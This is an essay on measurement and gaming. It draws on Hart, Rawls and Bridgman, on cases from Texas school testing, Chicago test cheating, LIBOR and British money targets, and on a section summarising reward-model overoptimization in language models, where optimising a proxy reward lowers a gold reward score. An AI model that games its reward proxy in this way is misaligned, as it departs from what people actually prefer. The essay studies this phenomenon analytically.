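The argument implies that gaming is impossible wherever there is no separate standard for judging a score. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a game with no such standard in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He was replying to people who say that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

Hart begins with an ordinary game in which the players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule. They then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, so in one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. Hart therefore argues that a ruling can be final without being infallible. If a drunken cricket scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though recording it was a mistake.

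He then imagines a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer can't make a mistake in this game, since there is "nothing for him to get 'right' or 'wrong'". A cricket player who says the score is 40 is applying the scoring rule unofficially and may be right even if the scorer disagrees, but a player who says the same in scorer's discretion can only be predicting what the scorer will announce.

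The distinction between a final score and an infallible one also applies to Texarkana. The court's ruling made the test score final for the purpose of payment, just as a scorer's ruling can make a run count even if it never happened. The contractors' defence also required the score to be infallible, which it could be only if the schools' goal had always been whatever score the test gave, as in the game of scorer's discretion.

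Scorer's discretion also shows how easily a target distinct from the score can return. Suppose one player bribes the scorer and wins by 900 points. The other players can't say that the score is wrong. But Hart remarks that such a game might be amusing if the scorer used his discretion with some regularity. If the players came to be amused, they can complain that the bribe spoiled their fun. Amusement is then a distinct target, and the briber has gamed the score relative to it. Gaming would be completely impossible only if the players wanted nothing from the game except points.

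Hart thinks one game can turn into the other. If a cricket scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players go along with it, at some point they are no longer playing cricket. Something similar could happen to a school that gradually stops caring about anything except scores. But Hart adds that the possibility of a school coming to want only scores is no evidence that it already does.

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) compares three kinds of procedure and finds cases in ordinary life where no independent standard exists for the right outcome. A criminal trial does have such a standard, because it aims to convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the crime. No trial can guarantee that result, so even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice. It can easily be gamed, since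 a guilty defendant can win an acquittal by frightening a witness.

When several people divide a cake, equal slices are also an independent standard, but here a procedure can guarantee them. One person cuts the cake and takes the last slice. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible, and can cut accurately, will cut equal slices. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. The goal still differs from the procedure, so, as with equivalent reward functions, gaming can be absent even though the identity claim is false.

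Rawls uses gambling as his example of pure procedural justice. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair. There is no correct distribution for the bets to find, so a gambler who loses everything can't object that someone else should have lost instead. This fits the argument that when no independent standard for a result exists, nobody can claim that the result misrepresents it.

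But Rawls requires that the bets be fair and voluntary, and that nobody cheat. The gamblers must also actually make the bets, because almost any distribution of money *could* have come about through fair gambling, and that possibility doesn't make it fair. So a gambler who loses to loaded dice can complain that the game the players agreed to never took place, without relying on any view about who should have won.

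## Can an operationalist object that the measurement was done improperly?

Someone who defines a goal by its measurement can object to a forged score because nobody carried out the measurement, much as a gambler can object to loaded dice.

Bridgman's definition supports this reply, because it identifies a concept with a set of operations, not with whatever number someone writes down afterwards. A surveyor who writes "40 metres" for the length of a house lot without leaving his car has performed none of the operations for measuring it, so on Bridgman's account he has no length to report. Similarly, if a teacher rubs out a pupil's answers and pencils in better ones, the resulting mark isn't the pupil's score. A strict operationalist can condemn both without appealing to any goal beyond the measurement.

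This reply shows that the identity claim is ambiguous. "The score" could mean any figure recorded as the score, or only the figure that a properly conducted test produces. If a school wants only the second kind, someone who forges a score has cheated it. The identity claim therefore allows for some cheating, but it matters how much of what people call gaming is cheating of this kind.

### A hand on the thermostat

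In *An analysis of Goodhart's law toward a shared conceptual framework of measurement*, Mari and Ruffini (2018) use a thermostat to argue that Goodhart's law, in Strathern's wording, is false as it stands. The user sets a temperature, and the heater runs until the sensor reads that temperature. Temperature has become a target, but the sensor measures it as well as before. They conclude that the law holds only if the thing being measured knows about the measurement, can change in response, and has an interest in doing so, as employees under evaluation do. The air in a room meets none of these conditions.

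Their conditions overlook other people who can reach the instrument and have an interest in its reading. Suppose a landlord has promised his tenant a flat at 20 degrees but pays for the heating himself, so he benefits when the thermostat reads high. On a cold day he closes his hand around the sensor. It reads 24, the heater stays off, and the room stays at 15.

The operationalist can explain what the landlord did wrong. Measuring the room's temperature requires hanging the sensor in the room's open air. The landlord didn't do this, so the reading of 24 degrees was never the room's temperature. The tenant can object on this ground without mentioning how cold she felt.

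Something similar may have happened in Paris. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, settled bets on the city's temperature using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026 the sensor's reading suddenly rose above the temperature anywhere else in Paris. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an anonymous user who had bet on a high of 22 degrees collected $21,398. Meteorologists decided the rise could not be natural, and the authorities began to investigate. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that anyone could reach the sensor from a public road and the leading theory involved a battery-powered hairdryer.

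The bettors had agreed to go by the reading, much as the schools in Texarkana had agreed to pay by the test score. If the theory is right that someone pointed a hairdryer at the sensor, an operationalist could still say that nobody had measured the day's temperature, because that is not part of a weather station's procedure. An inspector could also find evidence of tampering, such as a scorched sensor, without knowing how warm the afternoon really was. Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets* quotes the French weather service, which based its complaint partly on "physical findings on one of our instruments".

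### Cheating in Chicago's test records

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for forged scores in Chicago's public schools. They had pupils' answers to each question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test, from 1993 to 2000, but not the answer sheets, so they couldn't look for erasures.

The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to change the same run of answers on many sheets. If fifteen pupils in a weak class all correctly answer the last five questions, which are the hardest, someone may have helped them. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's background and scores in other years. They searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked whether answers across the whole test were unusually similar, whether the similarity was concentrated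 in certain questions, and whether pupils had missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

They combined these answer patterns with a measure of sudden jumps in scores. Cheating raises a class's scores in one year, and the gain usually disappears the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its average gain, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

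A class in the middle of the ranking in both years gets 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.1 the next gets 0.95² + 0.9², or about 1.71.

Either sign can have an innocent cause. Good teachers raise scores, and a class that has spent months on fractions may answer the fraction questions alike. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked at how often the two signs occurred together. The signs were nearly unrelated among classes with ordinary answer patterns, but the share of classes whose scores jumped and then fell back rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, and estimated that it occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

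They checked the method in several ways. When they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, they found no cheating. When they altered real data to imitate a teacher who changes six answers for half the class, they caught fewer than 60 percent. But when they imitated a good teacher who honestly raised scores by the same amount, they wrongly flagged only 2 percent.

In spring 2002 the school system also let them retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. In reading, the classes most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points over the year, about twice the city's average, and lost 16.2 of those points on the retest a few weeks later. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns scored half a point higher on the retest.

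The answer patterns are the kind of evidence an operationalist needs. The test procedure requires pupils to choose their own answers, and a block of unlikely, identical answers suggests that someone else chose them. The score jumps are harder for an operationalist to use. Jacob and Levitt expected them to fade because gains from cheating "do not represent real gains in knowledge". That explanation relies on something besides the score, so an operationalist could keep the statistical pattern but would have to give up the explanation.

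A bigger difficulty is that Jacob and Levitt couldn't tell whether a teacher had changed the answer sheets or taught the questions beforehand, because both can give a class the same unlikely answers. A teacher who changes a sheet has interfered with the test. But if a teacher has taught a reading passage that later appears on the test, the pupils can still read the questions and choose their own answers on the day, and a machine can still count them correctly. Chicago told schools to keep the tests in a secure place, so a teacher who used them early was breaking a rule. Without some such rule, the operationalist has no grounds for objecting to the early teaching.

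Jacob and Levitt also describe a borderline case. The test had no penalty for guessing, and in many classes almost every answer sheet ended in a long row of the same letter. They suspected that teachers had filled in the blanks, but they left these cases out, partly because a teacher could claim to have told the pupils to fill them in that way as a sensible test strategy.

If each question has four choices, guessing the answers to eight blank questions adds about two marks on average, whether the teacher or the pupil guesses. The operationalist has to reject the extra marks if the teacher guessed and accept them if the pupil did. But the pupil knows the same amount in both cases, so checking whether someone followed the procedure is different from checking whether the score exaggerates what the pupil knows.

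### The interest rate that banks made up

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, looks like an ideal concept for an operationalist. It was a benchmark used to set other interest rates. A borrower might agree to pay 2 percentage points above LIBOR, for example. In 2012 contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on it. Lord Leggatt (2025) describes how it worked in the UK Supreme Court judgment *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted a rate. The US dollar panel had 16 banks. An agent discarded the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight to get LIBOR.

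Each bank had to submit the rate at which it could borrow if it asked other banks for offers "in reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. and then accepted one. Usually the bank hadn't asked for any offers, so the employee who submitted the rate had to estimate it.

In November 2005, a Deutsche Bank employee planned to submit 4.29 percent for one-month dollar loans. A colleague in New York told him that the bank's traders would prefer a higher figure, because they were due to receive payments linked to LIBOR on about $15 billion. He submitted 4.295 instead. The other seven figures in the average were all 4.29, so LIBOR came out at 4.29063 instead of 4.29. Over a month, that difference is worth about $7,800 on $15 billion.

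The agent did the arithmetic correctly. Whether anyone departed from the procedure depends on how one describes the bank's part in it. If the bank only had to submit a number, it did so. If it had to submit its opinion of its own borrowing rate, then it matters whether the employee believed that rate was 0.005 higher. Leggatt makes a related point when he writes that a submitted rate is "simply a number", which can be false or misleading only if someone presents it as something it is not.

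Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud for trying to influence LIBOR. Another jury convicted Carlo Palombo of Barclays in 2019 over EURIBOR, a similar rate for the euro. Hayes admitted he had asked for figures that would help his trades, but said he had only wanted submitters to choose among rates they honestly considered correct. If a bank might have had to pay anything from 2.50 to 2.53 percent, he saw nothing false in submitting whichever of those figures suited him. The judge at Hayes's trial told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be a genuine answer, even if the bank would have submitted the same figure anyway.

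In July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that instruction and quashed both convictions. It held that a submission was genuine if the submitter really held the opinion it expressed, and that whether the submitter did so was a question of fact for the jury. Jurors could treat the influence of trading as evidence that the submitter did not hold that opinion, but the judge could not instruct them to. The court did not clear Hayes of dishonesty, and Leggatt wrote that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted him. The Serious Fraud Office said in its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) that it would not seek a retrial.

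The judgment partly helps the operationalist, because it means that a submission can be false simply because the submitter didn't believe it, even when there is no single true borrowing rate to compare it with. But the belief has to be about what the bank would pay to borrow, which is not one of the numbers that go into the average. If the procedure required no such belief, a bank could submit any figure it liked.

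In a 2022 case about Deutsche Bank's submissions, a US appeals court tried to judge whether a rate was false without relying on the submitter's opinion. It held that a rate was not false if the bank could have requested, received and accepted an offer at that rate, whatever its motive for submitting it. Leggatt points out that nobody could ever show a submission was too high under this test, because a bank can always find someone willing to lend to it at more than the market rate.

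People who knew these procedures well also disagreed about whether following them allowed banks to consider their own trades. The question put to the banks did not mention trading advantage, but an English appeal court decided in 2015 that banks could not take it into account, because doing so was contrary to the definition and to "the whole object of the exercise". Leggatt called this reading of the document "unimpeachable", although he held that it didn't settle what the jury had to decide. But Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of the EURIBOR code, said in a witness statement that under his rules a bank with two equally appropriate rates could submit whichever suited it commercially. The English judges settled the matter partly by considering what LIBOR was for.

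### Who chooses the rules?

The Texarkana contract did not prohibit teaching to the test, so an operationalist can't say that the contractors broke its rules. She can say that it should have prohibited showing pupils the questions. But under strict operationalism, a test with secret questions and a test with familiar questions measure different things, and neither is a faulty version of the other. She needs a reason to prefer the secret questions, and the usual reason is that the scores better indicate how well pupils read.

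Bridgman thought that experiments could settle which details of a procedure matter. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagines measuring a moving streetcar with a metre stick, and wonders whether to jump on from behind or let the car pick him up in front. An experiment could show whether this choice changes the result, but not which result to keep if it does. Similarly, showing pupils the test questions raises their scores, and so does teaching them to read, but the rise alone doesn't show which method is proper. Jacob and Levitt cite studies which found that schools tried to feed pupils more calories on test days. If the extra calories raise scores, someone still has to decide whether to allow them. Late in life, Bridgman admitted that he had not really analysed "what it is that makes an operation suitable".

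Even the thermostat example depends on a choice of this kind. The landlord's hand spoils the measurement because the tenant wants to know the temperature of the air in the room. A nurse checking for a fever wants to know the patient's temperature, so contact with warm skin is an essential step in that procedure.

The operationalist can answer that once the rules are listed, the reasons for choosing them don't matter. A football referee can enforce the offside rule without any opinion about its purpose, and an inspector with a list of test rules can identify a forged answer sheet without knowing why anyone wanted the test. The test's purpose helps explain why people adopted the definition, but the definition needn't include it.

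This is a good answer for anything on the list, and for some unforeseen tricks if the rules are broad enough. For example, a rule that nothing warmer than the air may come within two metres of a sensor excludes hairdryers, even if its author was thinking only of bonfires.

School tests are harder to protect in this way, because teachers have all year to influence the scores, and it is their job to do so. A rule against everything that raises scores would prohibit teaching. If the rules instead ban only specific practices, people will find others. Jacob and Levitt think the number of ways to game such a system is "virtually infinite". Nichols and Berliner (2005), in *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing*, collected hundreds of press reports about American schools. In Austin, Texas, administrators gave low-scoring pupils identification numbers that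 didn't match their earlier ones, knowing that the state would then leave those pupils out of the schools' ratings. No one had to change any answers. In Tennessee, some teachers reported that schools had kept weak pupils out of class on test days.

If a trick breaks none of the listed rules, a strict operationalist has to accept the score. She can add a rule for next time. Parliament did something like this in 2012, after the events for which Hayes stood trial, when it criminalized false or misleading statements made for use in setting a benchmark. But on her view the score under the old rules was valid, and the new rules define a different concept. She can't say that the new rule closes a loophole, because a loophole is a gap between what the rules allow and what their authors wanted.

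An operationalist could try a general rule against raising scores "improperly", but then she would have to explain what makes a method improper. If she allowed scores to rise only when pupils had become better readers, she would be naming reading as the goal, rather than the test score.

An operationalist can object without appealing to anything beyond measurement. For example, a school might want pupils to do well on a much longer test than the one it gives them, and scores on the short test might predict this better when its questions are secret. She would then have a reason to prohibit teaching the questions, and to condemn new tricks as people invent them. But the score on the short test would no longer be her goal, so she would have given up her original claim that the two are identical.

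## Can gaming be recognised by comparing two measures?

An operationalist can stop defining her goal as the rewarded score and define it as another score instead, such as the one on the longer test. This is the hardest of her possible replies to answer, because it gives her a target distinct from the rewarded score without any goal beyond measurement. Many of the best-known studies of gaming compare two sets of figures in this way.

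### Money in Britain after 1971

In the late 1960s the International Monetary Fund was lending to Britain and setting limits on its credit. To set a limit, the Fund forecast national income and calculated how much money people would want to hold at that income. This method works only if demand for money is predictable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* that the Bank of England asked him to find out whether it was. In 1970 he and his colleague Andrew Crockett reported that money had a fairly stable relationship to incomes and interest rates under both of its usual definitions. The first, M1 or narrow money, is roughly cash plus deposits that people can spend at once. The second, M3 or broad money, adds deposits that earn interest.

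The Bank wanted to stop limiting bank lending by decree, and it used this finding to support its case. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the amount of money through interest rates alone. In September 1971 it lifted the limits and ended the agreement under which the main banks had fixed their interest rates.

Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested how well the old relationship had survived. The basic equation was

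ln M* = a + b ln Y + ln P + c ln(1 + r),

where M* is the money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is an interest rate. Hacche assumed that people close only part of the gap between the money they have and the money they want in any one quarter. For M3 the estimate was 36 percent of the gap. He fitted the equations to figures from late 1963 to autumn 1971, then used them to forecast the next ten quarters from the actual incomes, prices and interest rates.

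M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen by chance about once in twenty quarters. The M1 equation had errors that large in only two quarters.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, attributes the difference to banks beginning to compete for deposits. A company with money in the bank and an unused overdraft can pay a bill from either. If borrowing costs much more than deposits earn, it uses its deposits. Once banks were bidding for deposits, the gap between the two rates shrank, and at times in 1972 and 1973 it reversed. A company that could borrow £1 million at 10 percent and deposit it at 10.5 percent would make £5,000 a year, and M3 would rise by £1 million although nobody had bought or produced anything. Bankers and officials called this the merry-go-round.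 Goodhart still thinks that much of the rise in M3 was "artificial". In February 1971 he had advised the Bank to concentrate on M1, because M3 might mislead it after the reform, but the Bank toned down the advice before sending its paper to the Treasury.

Goodhart's law began as a footnote to a paper for the 1975 conference in Sydney, which he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He had noticed that the equations failed in most developed countries, and usually failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own account, he calls money an "intermediate" target and controlling inflation the "final objective".

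An operationalist can consistently accept all of this, because government statisticians published M3, M1 and national income, and she can define inflation as the change in a particular price index. Davies, in *Goodhart as epistemologist*, concludes that officials should target what they care about instead of an easier-to-measure proxy, and notes that central banks now mostly target the inflation rate itself. But the inflation rate is also a measure, so following his advice means replacing one measure with another.

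The breakdown of 1972 and 1973 was hardly gaming, because nobody was trying to improve the M3 figure. The banks wanted customers and the companies wanted a small profit. Something closer to gaming followed after the Bank introduced a new scheme at the end of 1973. The scheme, devised by Goodhart and nicknamed the "corset", penalised banks for taking in too many new interest-bearing deposits. Banks learned to arrange credit without it passing through their deposits, so M3 did not include it. When the Bank removed the corset in the summer of 1980, its staff expected M3 to rise by a little over 2 percent in June as this business came back, but it rose by nearly 5 percent. If the Bank's target was less credit, the banks had been holding M3 down without advancing that target, and the jump was evidence of how far they had held it down.

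The figures could not show who or what had failed. Goodhart blamed the banks' new freedom to compete for the surge of 1972 and 1973, while critics blamed the Bank for letting the money supply grow too fast. Hacche listed other possibilities, including that the equations had left something out from the start. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, a kind of deposit that the main banks had just begun to issue in their own names, the surge became easier to explain. *A transactions demand for money*, a later Bank of England article, distinguishes the equations' failure to forecast from the conclusion drawn from it, saying that the failure "was interpreted as meaning" that the stable relationship had broken down.

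Inflation rose to a peak of over 25 percent after the surge in M3, which persuaded British monetarists, who hold that growth in money drives inflation, that M3 had been the right figure to watch. In the early 1980s M3 again grew quickly, but inflation fell, and by the narrower measures policy had been too tight if anything. *The 1981 Budget* notes that the link between M1 and national income survived the 1970s but the link between M3 and inflation did not. Anyone with the published tables could have seen in 1973 that M3 was growing faster than M1, but well-informed people disagreed about whether the extra growth was a warning or could be ignored.

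### The Texas miracle

In the 1990s Texas judged its schools largely by the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to finish high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people began to talk about a "Texas miracle".

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in the RAND paper *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, checked the rise in TAAS scores against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). This federal test has no rewards or penalties attached, so it served as an audit measure. Only a sample of schools takes it, and each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more than one pupil could finish. Trained staff give NAEP, whereas Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils. The state published the TAAS questions each year, and the next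 year's questions were much like them.

Klein and colleagues compared the pupils in a grade with those in the same grade four years later. To put the two tests on a common scale, they divided each change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 on this scale.

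Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on NAEP by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the country as a whole. On the TAAS they rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. Eighth-grade mathematics followed the same pattern. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas's NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 were larger than those in the rest of the country, but its TAAS gains were much larger still.

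The two tests also gave conflicting evidence about whether black and Hispanic pupils were catching up. On NAEP, the gap between white and black fourth-graders in reading was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On the TAAS, it was about half that size and shrinking fast, and state officials were publicly taking credit for closing it.

Klein and colleagues thought that schools were probably spending a lot of time on narrow preparation for the TAAS, perhaps especially schools with many poor and minority pupils. But they admitted that they did not know the cause, and part of the pattern may have arisen without gaming. A pupil who already gets nearly every question right has little room to improve. Since more of the top scorers were white, an easy test would narrow the gap between white and minority pupils even if nobody gamed it. This ceiling does not explain the overall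 TAAS gains, because it would have made them smaller.

*The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* (Haney, 2000) collects more comparisons of this kind. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils who passed all parts of the TAAS needed to graduate rose by 20 percent, while the share who passed all parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2 percent to 43.3 percent. Haney also found that the number of tenth-graders whose scores did not count because their schools had classified them as special education students nearly doubled between 1994 and 1998. He discloses that he had been an expert witness against Texas in an unsuccessful lawsuit over the graduation test.

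Schools that leave out weak pupils can raise their average on both tests at once. Klein and colleagues warned that even the modest NAEP gains might be too high because Texas had been excluding more pupils with disabilities while the country as a whole excluded fewer. Two scores that rise together may therefore both be misleading, and checking only for a gap between them would not reveal the problem.

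### The case against the comparison

The RAND paper by Klein and colleagues came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. It seemed to contradict a RAND study published earlier that year by a team led by David Grissmer. Grissmer's team had used seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996, adjusted the results for pupils' backgrounds, and rated Texas highly for improvement. Klein and colleagues used a different set of tests, including those of 1998, made no such adjustment, and found little special about Texas. *RAND versus RAND*, an article in Education Next, compared the two studies and concluded that neither stood up to much scrutiny.

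This dispute is about how well Texas did on NAEP compared with other states. It leaves the difference between the two tests largely unchanged, but it shows that the results of an audit measure need interpretation. Two teams at the same institute drew opposite conclusions from the same federal test because they chose different years and disagreed about what to adjust for.

Education Next also argued that pupils should be expected to improve more on the TAAS than on NAEP, because Texas had written the TAAS to match its own curriculum while NAEP followed a national outline. If Texas schools spent more time on fractions, for example, and the TAAS had many questions on them where NAEP had few, pupils could have learned real mathematics that NAEP hardly measured. Klein and colleagues could not rule this out because they had not compared the content of the two tests in detail, which they said was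 beyond the scope of their paper.

They did have some evidence from 20 Texas schools, where they had given about 2,000 fifth-graders three other tests a few weeks after the TAAS. They calculated correlations between the schools' average scores, where 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. The TAAS mathematics test had a correlation of 0.85 with the TAAS reading test but only 0.02 with another mathematics test. A school's TAAS mathematics score was therefore a good guide to its TAAS reading score but almost no guide to its score on the other mathematics test.

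Twenty schools from one part of the state are a weak basis for any conclusion, as Klein and colleagues said themselves, even though this result looks damning. They found, oddly, that schools with more poor pupils had lower scores on the other tests but not on TAAS. Education Next replied that across all Texas schools, TAAS scores did fall as poverty rose, as one would expect. The statewide comparison with NAEP is much better evidence than the small study.

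### A district that changed its test

If two tests merely cover different material, the difference between their scores should not depend on which test a district currently cares about. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial test with another. The average third-grade mathematics score fell by about half a school year after the switch, then returned to its earlier level over the next few years. When the researchers gave the old test again to a sample of classes, scores on it had dropped by roughly as much as scores on the new test had risen.

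The district's students scored high on the old test while it was in use and much lower a few years after it was dropped. A fixed difference in difficulty or content between the two tests can't explain that decline, since neither test had changed. This makes the study more informative than the Texas comparison, even though it covers only one district.

It still doesn't show that anyone coached the pupils in tricks. Teachers may have started teaching what the new test covered and stopped teaching what only the old one covered. The pupils would then have known more of one kind of mathematics and less of another, and whether the district lost anything depends on which kind it wanted them to know.

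The researcher Richard Phelps is unimpressed by the study, partly because it identified neither the district nor the tests, but mainly because of its explanation. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) revisits a 1980s scandal that began when a West Virginia physician, John Cannell, wondered why his state's pupils scored above the national average on a commercial test when the state did poorly by other measures. Cannell found that every state was reporting elementary-school scores above the national average. School districts bought these tests off the shelf, and staff could read the questions in advance, reuse the same version for years, allow extra time and mark the papers themselves.

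Many education researchers blamed high stakes for the inflated scores. Phelps reanalysed Cannell's data and found no sign that states with high-stakes testing had inflated their scores more. Generally weak performance was the best predictor of inflation, whether or not the state had a high-stakes test. He also argues that researchers had counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers reported the results, which would include nearly every state test. If the term covers only tests with direct consequences for pupils or teachers, all but one of the tests in Cannell's data had low stakes. Phelps concludes that scores rise artificially where security is lax, whatever the stakes.

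His evidence is a good reason to doubt that stakes alone explain the scandal. It is less persuasive about Texas, where the state wrote a new version of the test every year. Teachers who test their own pupils can still help them, though. Pressure and poor security can also work together, since people under pressure have a reason to cheat and poor security lets them do it.

If teachers read out answers or gave extra time, the operationalist can throw out the scores without a second test, because the teachers didn't follow the procedure. If they drilled pupils on familiar types of question, which the rules allowed, she has to compare the scores with another measure. A survey suggests that this kind of preparation mattered in Kentucky. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, asked teachers why scores on the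 state's new test had gone up at first. The teachers gave much more credit to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Phelps and the researchers he criticises agree that many published scores were too high, but disagree about why. Cannell and Koretz each first had reason to think the scores were too high because one measure did not fit with others. To settle the disagreement about the cause, the two sides have had to look at other kinds of evidence, such as who kept the test papers and how teachers spent their lessons.

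### A target made of numbers

Critics of the school studies can always ask whether the audit test measured the right thing. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this objection by deciding in advance what the right thing is, as Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using language models that are small by current standards.

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score is a proxy for what people prefer. Finding out when a rising score stops reflecting those preferences is expensive, because people would have to judge huge numbers of answers. Gao and his colleagues replaced the people with a large, fixed reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller proxy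 models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected or trained for answers that scored well on a proxy, and recorded how the gold model scored the same answers.

The simpler of their two methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other, reinforcement learning, adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. To compare the two, they measured how far each had moved the answers from those of the original model. They defined this distance, d, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly as n increases.

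The change in the gold score, R, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β to their results. For best-of-n sampling, both varied with the size of the proxy model, while for reinforcement learning they used one α for every size and let only β vary. Roughly, α represents the early gains from optimising the proxy, and β the losses that build up as optimisation continues. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, even while the proxy score keeps rising.

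With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises the winner's proxy score further but lowers its gold score to 0.66, because the extra searching mostly finds answers that the proxy overrates. Larger proxy models, and those trained on more of the gold model's choices, showed less of this decline.

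In these experiments, the target is only the output of a program, as an operationalist would require. It still makes sense to say that the later answers gamed the proxy, and the researchers could say by how much. So people can detect gaming even when a measure completely defines the target, provided that measure is not the one being optimised.

The gold model had learned from human choices, so in ordinary use it would be a proxy with errors. Inside the experiment it can't make errors, for the same reason that a strict operationalist's vocabulary test can't be wrong about vocabulary. Outside experiments like this one, nobody has a gold model to consult. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call the goal behind a proxy "unknown" in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, which analyses how a proxy and a goal can be causally connected.

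### From a gap to an accusation

Anyone can check that Texas reading scores rose by at least 0.31 on the TAAS and by no more than 0.15 on NAEP. Calling this gaming means also claiming that Texas was using the TAAS as a proxy for something NAEP captures better, and that schools had raised their TAAS scores in ways that did little to improve the thing it stood for. The gap between the scores can't establish those claims by itself. Klein and colleagues quote the testing expert Robert Linn, who wrote that such a divergence "does not prove that NAEP is right and the state assessment is misleading", though he thought it raised serious questions about the state's claims.

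Klein and colleagues also ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from reading and mathematics in the rest of the country. Their question assumes that the TAAS and NAEP reading tests are meant to measure the same thing, which a strict operationalist can't assume. If a rod and a beam of light define two concepts of length, then the two tests define two concepts of reading, and scores on one can rise faster than scores on the other without contradiction.

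She can still accuse the schools of gaming if she has said that she wants the kind of reading that NAEP measures, but her accusation depends on that choice as well as on the scores. A Texas official who wanted the kind that TAAS measures could look at the same scores and conclude that the schools had succeeded in ways NAEP largely didn't measure. The Bank of England was in a better position because it had said that it was tracking the money supply in order to control inflation. Gao and his colleagues didn't have this problem because they chose the target themselves before they started.

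The researchers' graphs would look the same if they had forgotten which model was the gold one. A reader could see that one line kept rising while another rose and then fell, and could guess that someone had been optimising the first. But if the researchers had also plotted the average number of commas in each answer, that line might have risen and fallen too. Nobody would have called that gaming, because nobody was trying to get answers with more commas.

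## When two measures disagree, which one has authority?

The researchers with the gold model had decided in advance which measure to believe, but people who compare two ordinary measures often haven't. Anyone who calls a gap between the two a sign of gaming is using one measure to judge the other. A strict operationalist, who sees only two quantities moving apart, can ask why the second measure shouldn't be used to judge the first instead.

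### From interviews to placements

Campbell describes an employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled. The staff rushed their interviews and found people few suitable jobs. Staff judged by the number of people they placed in work concentrated on those who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as creaming.

A count of placements can show what is wrong with a count of interviews, but placements need checking too once they are rewarded. If the office rewarded staff for placing long-term unemployed people, staff could find them jobs that lasted only a week. Counting only people still in work after six months would reveal this, but that count might also become unreliable if staff were rewarded for it.

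In practice an office can often live with this regress, because it only needs a measure that nobody is currently trying to raise, which is easier to find than one that nobody could ever game. But leaving a measure unrewarded may not be enough to protect it. In *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), V. F. Ridgway argued, according to a web summary, that people are likely to treat even a measure meant purely for information as defining what matters in their job.

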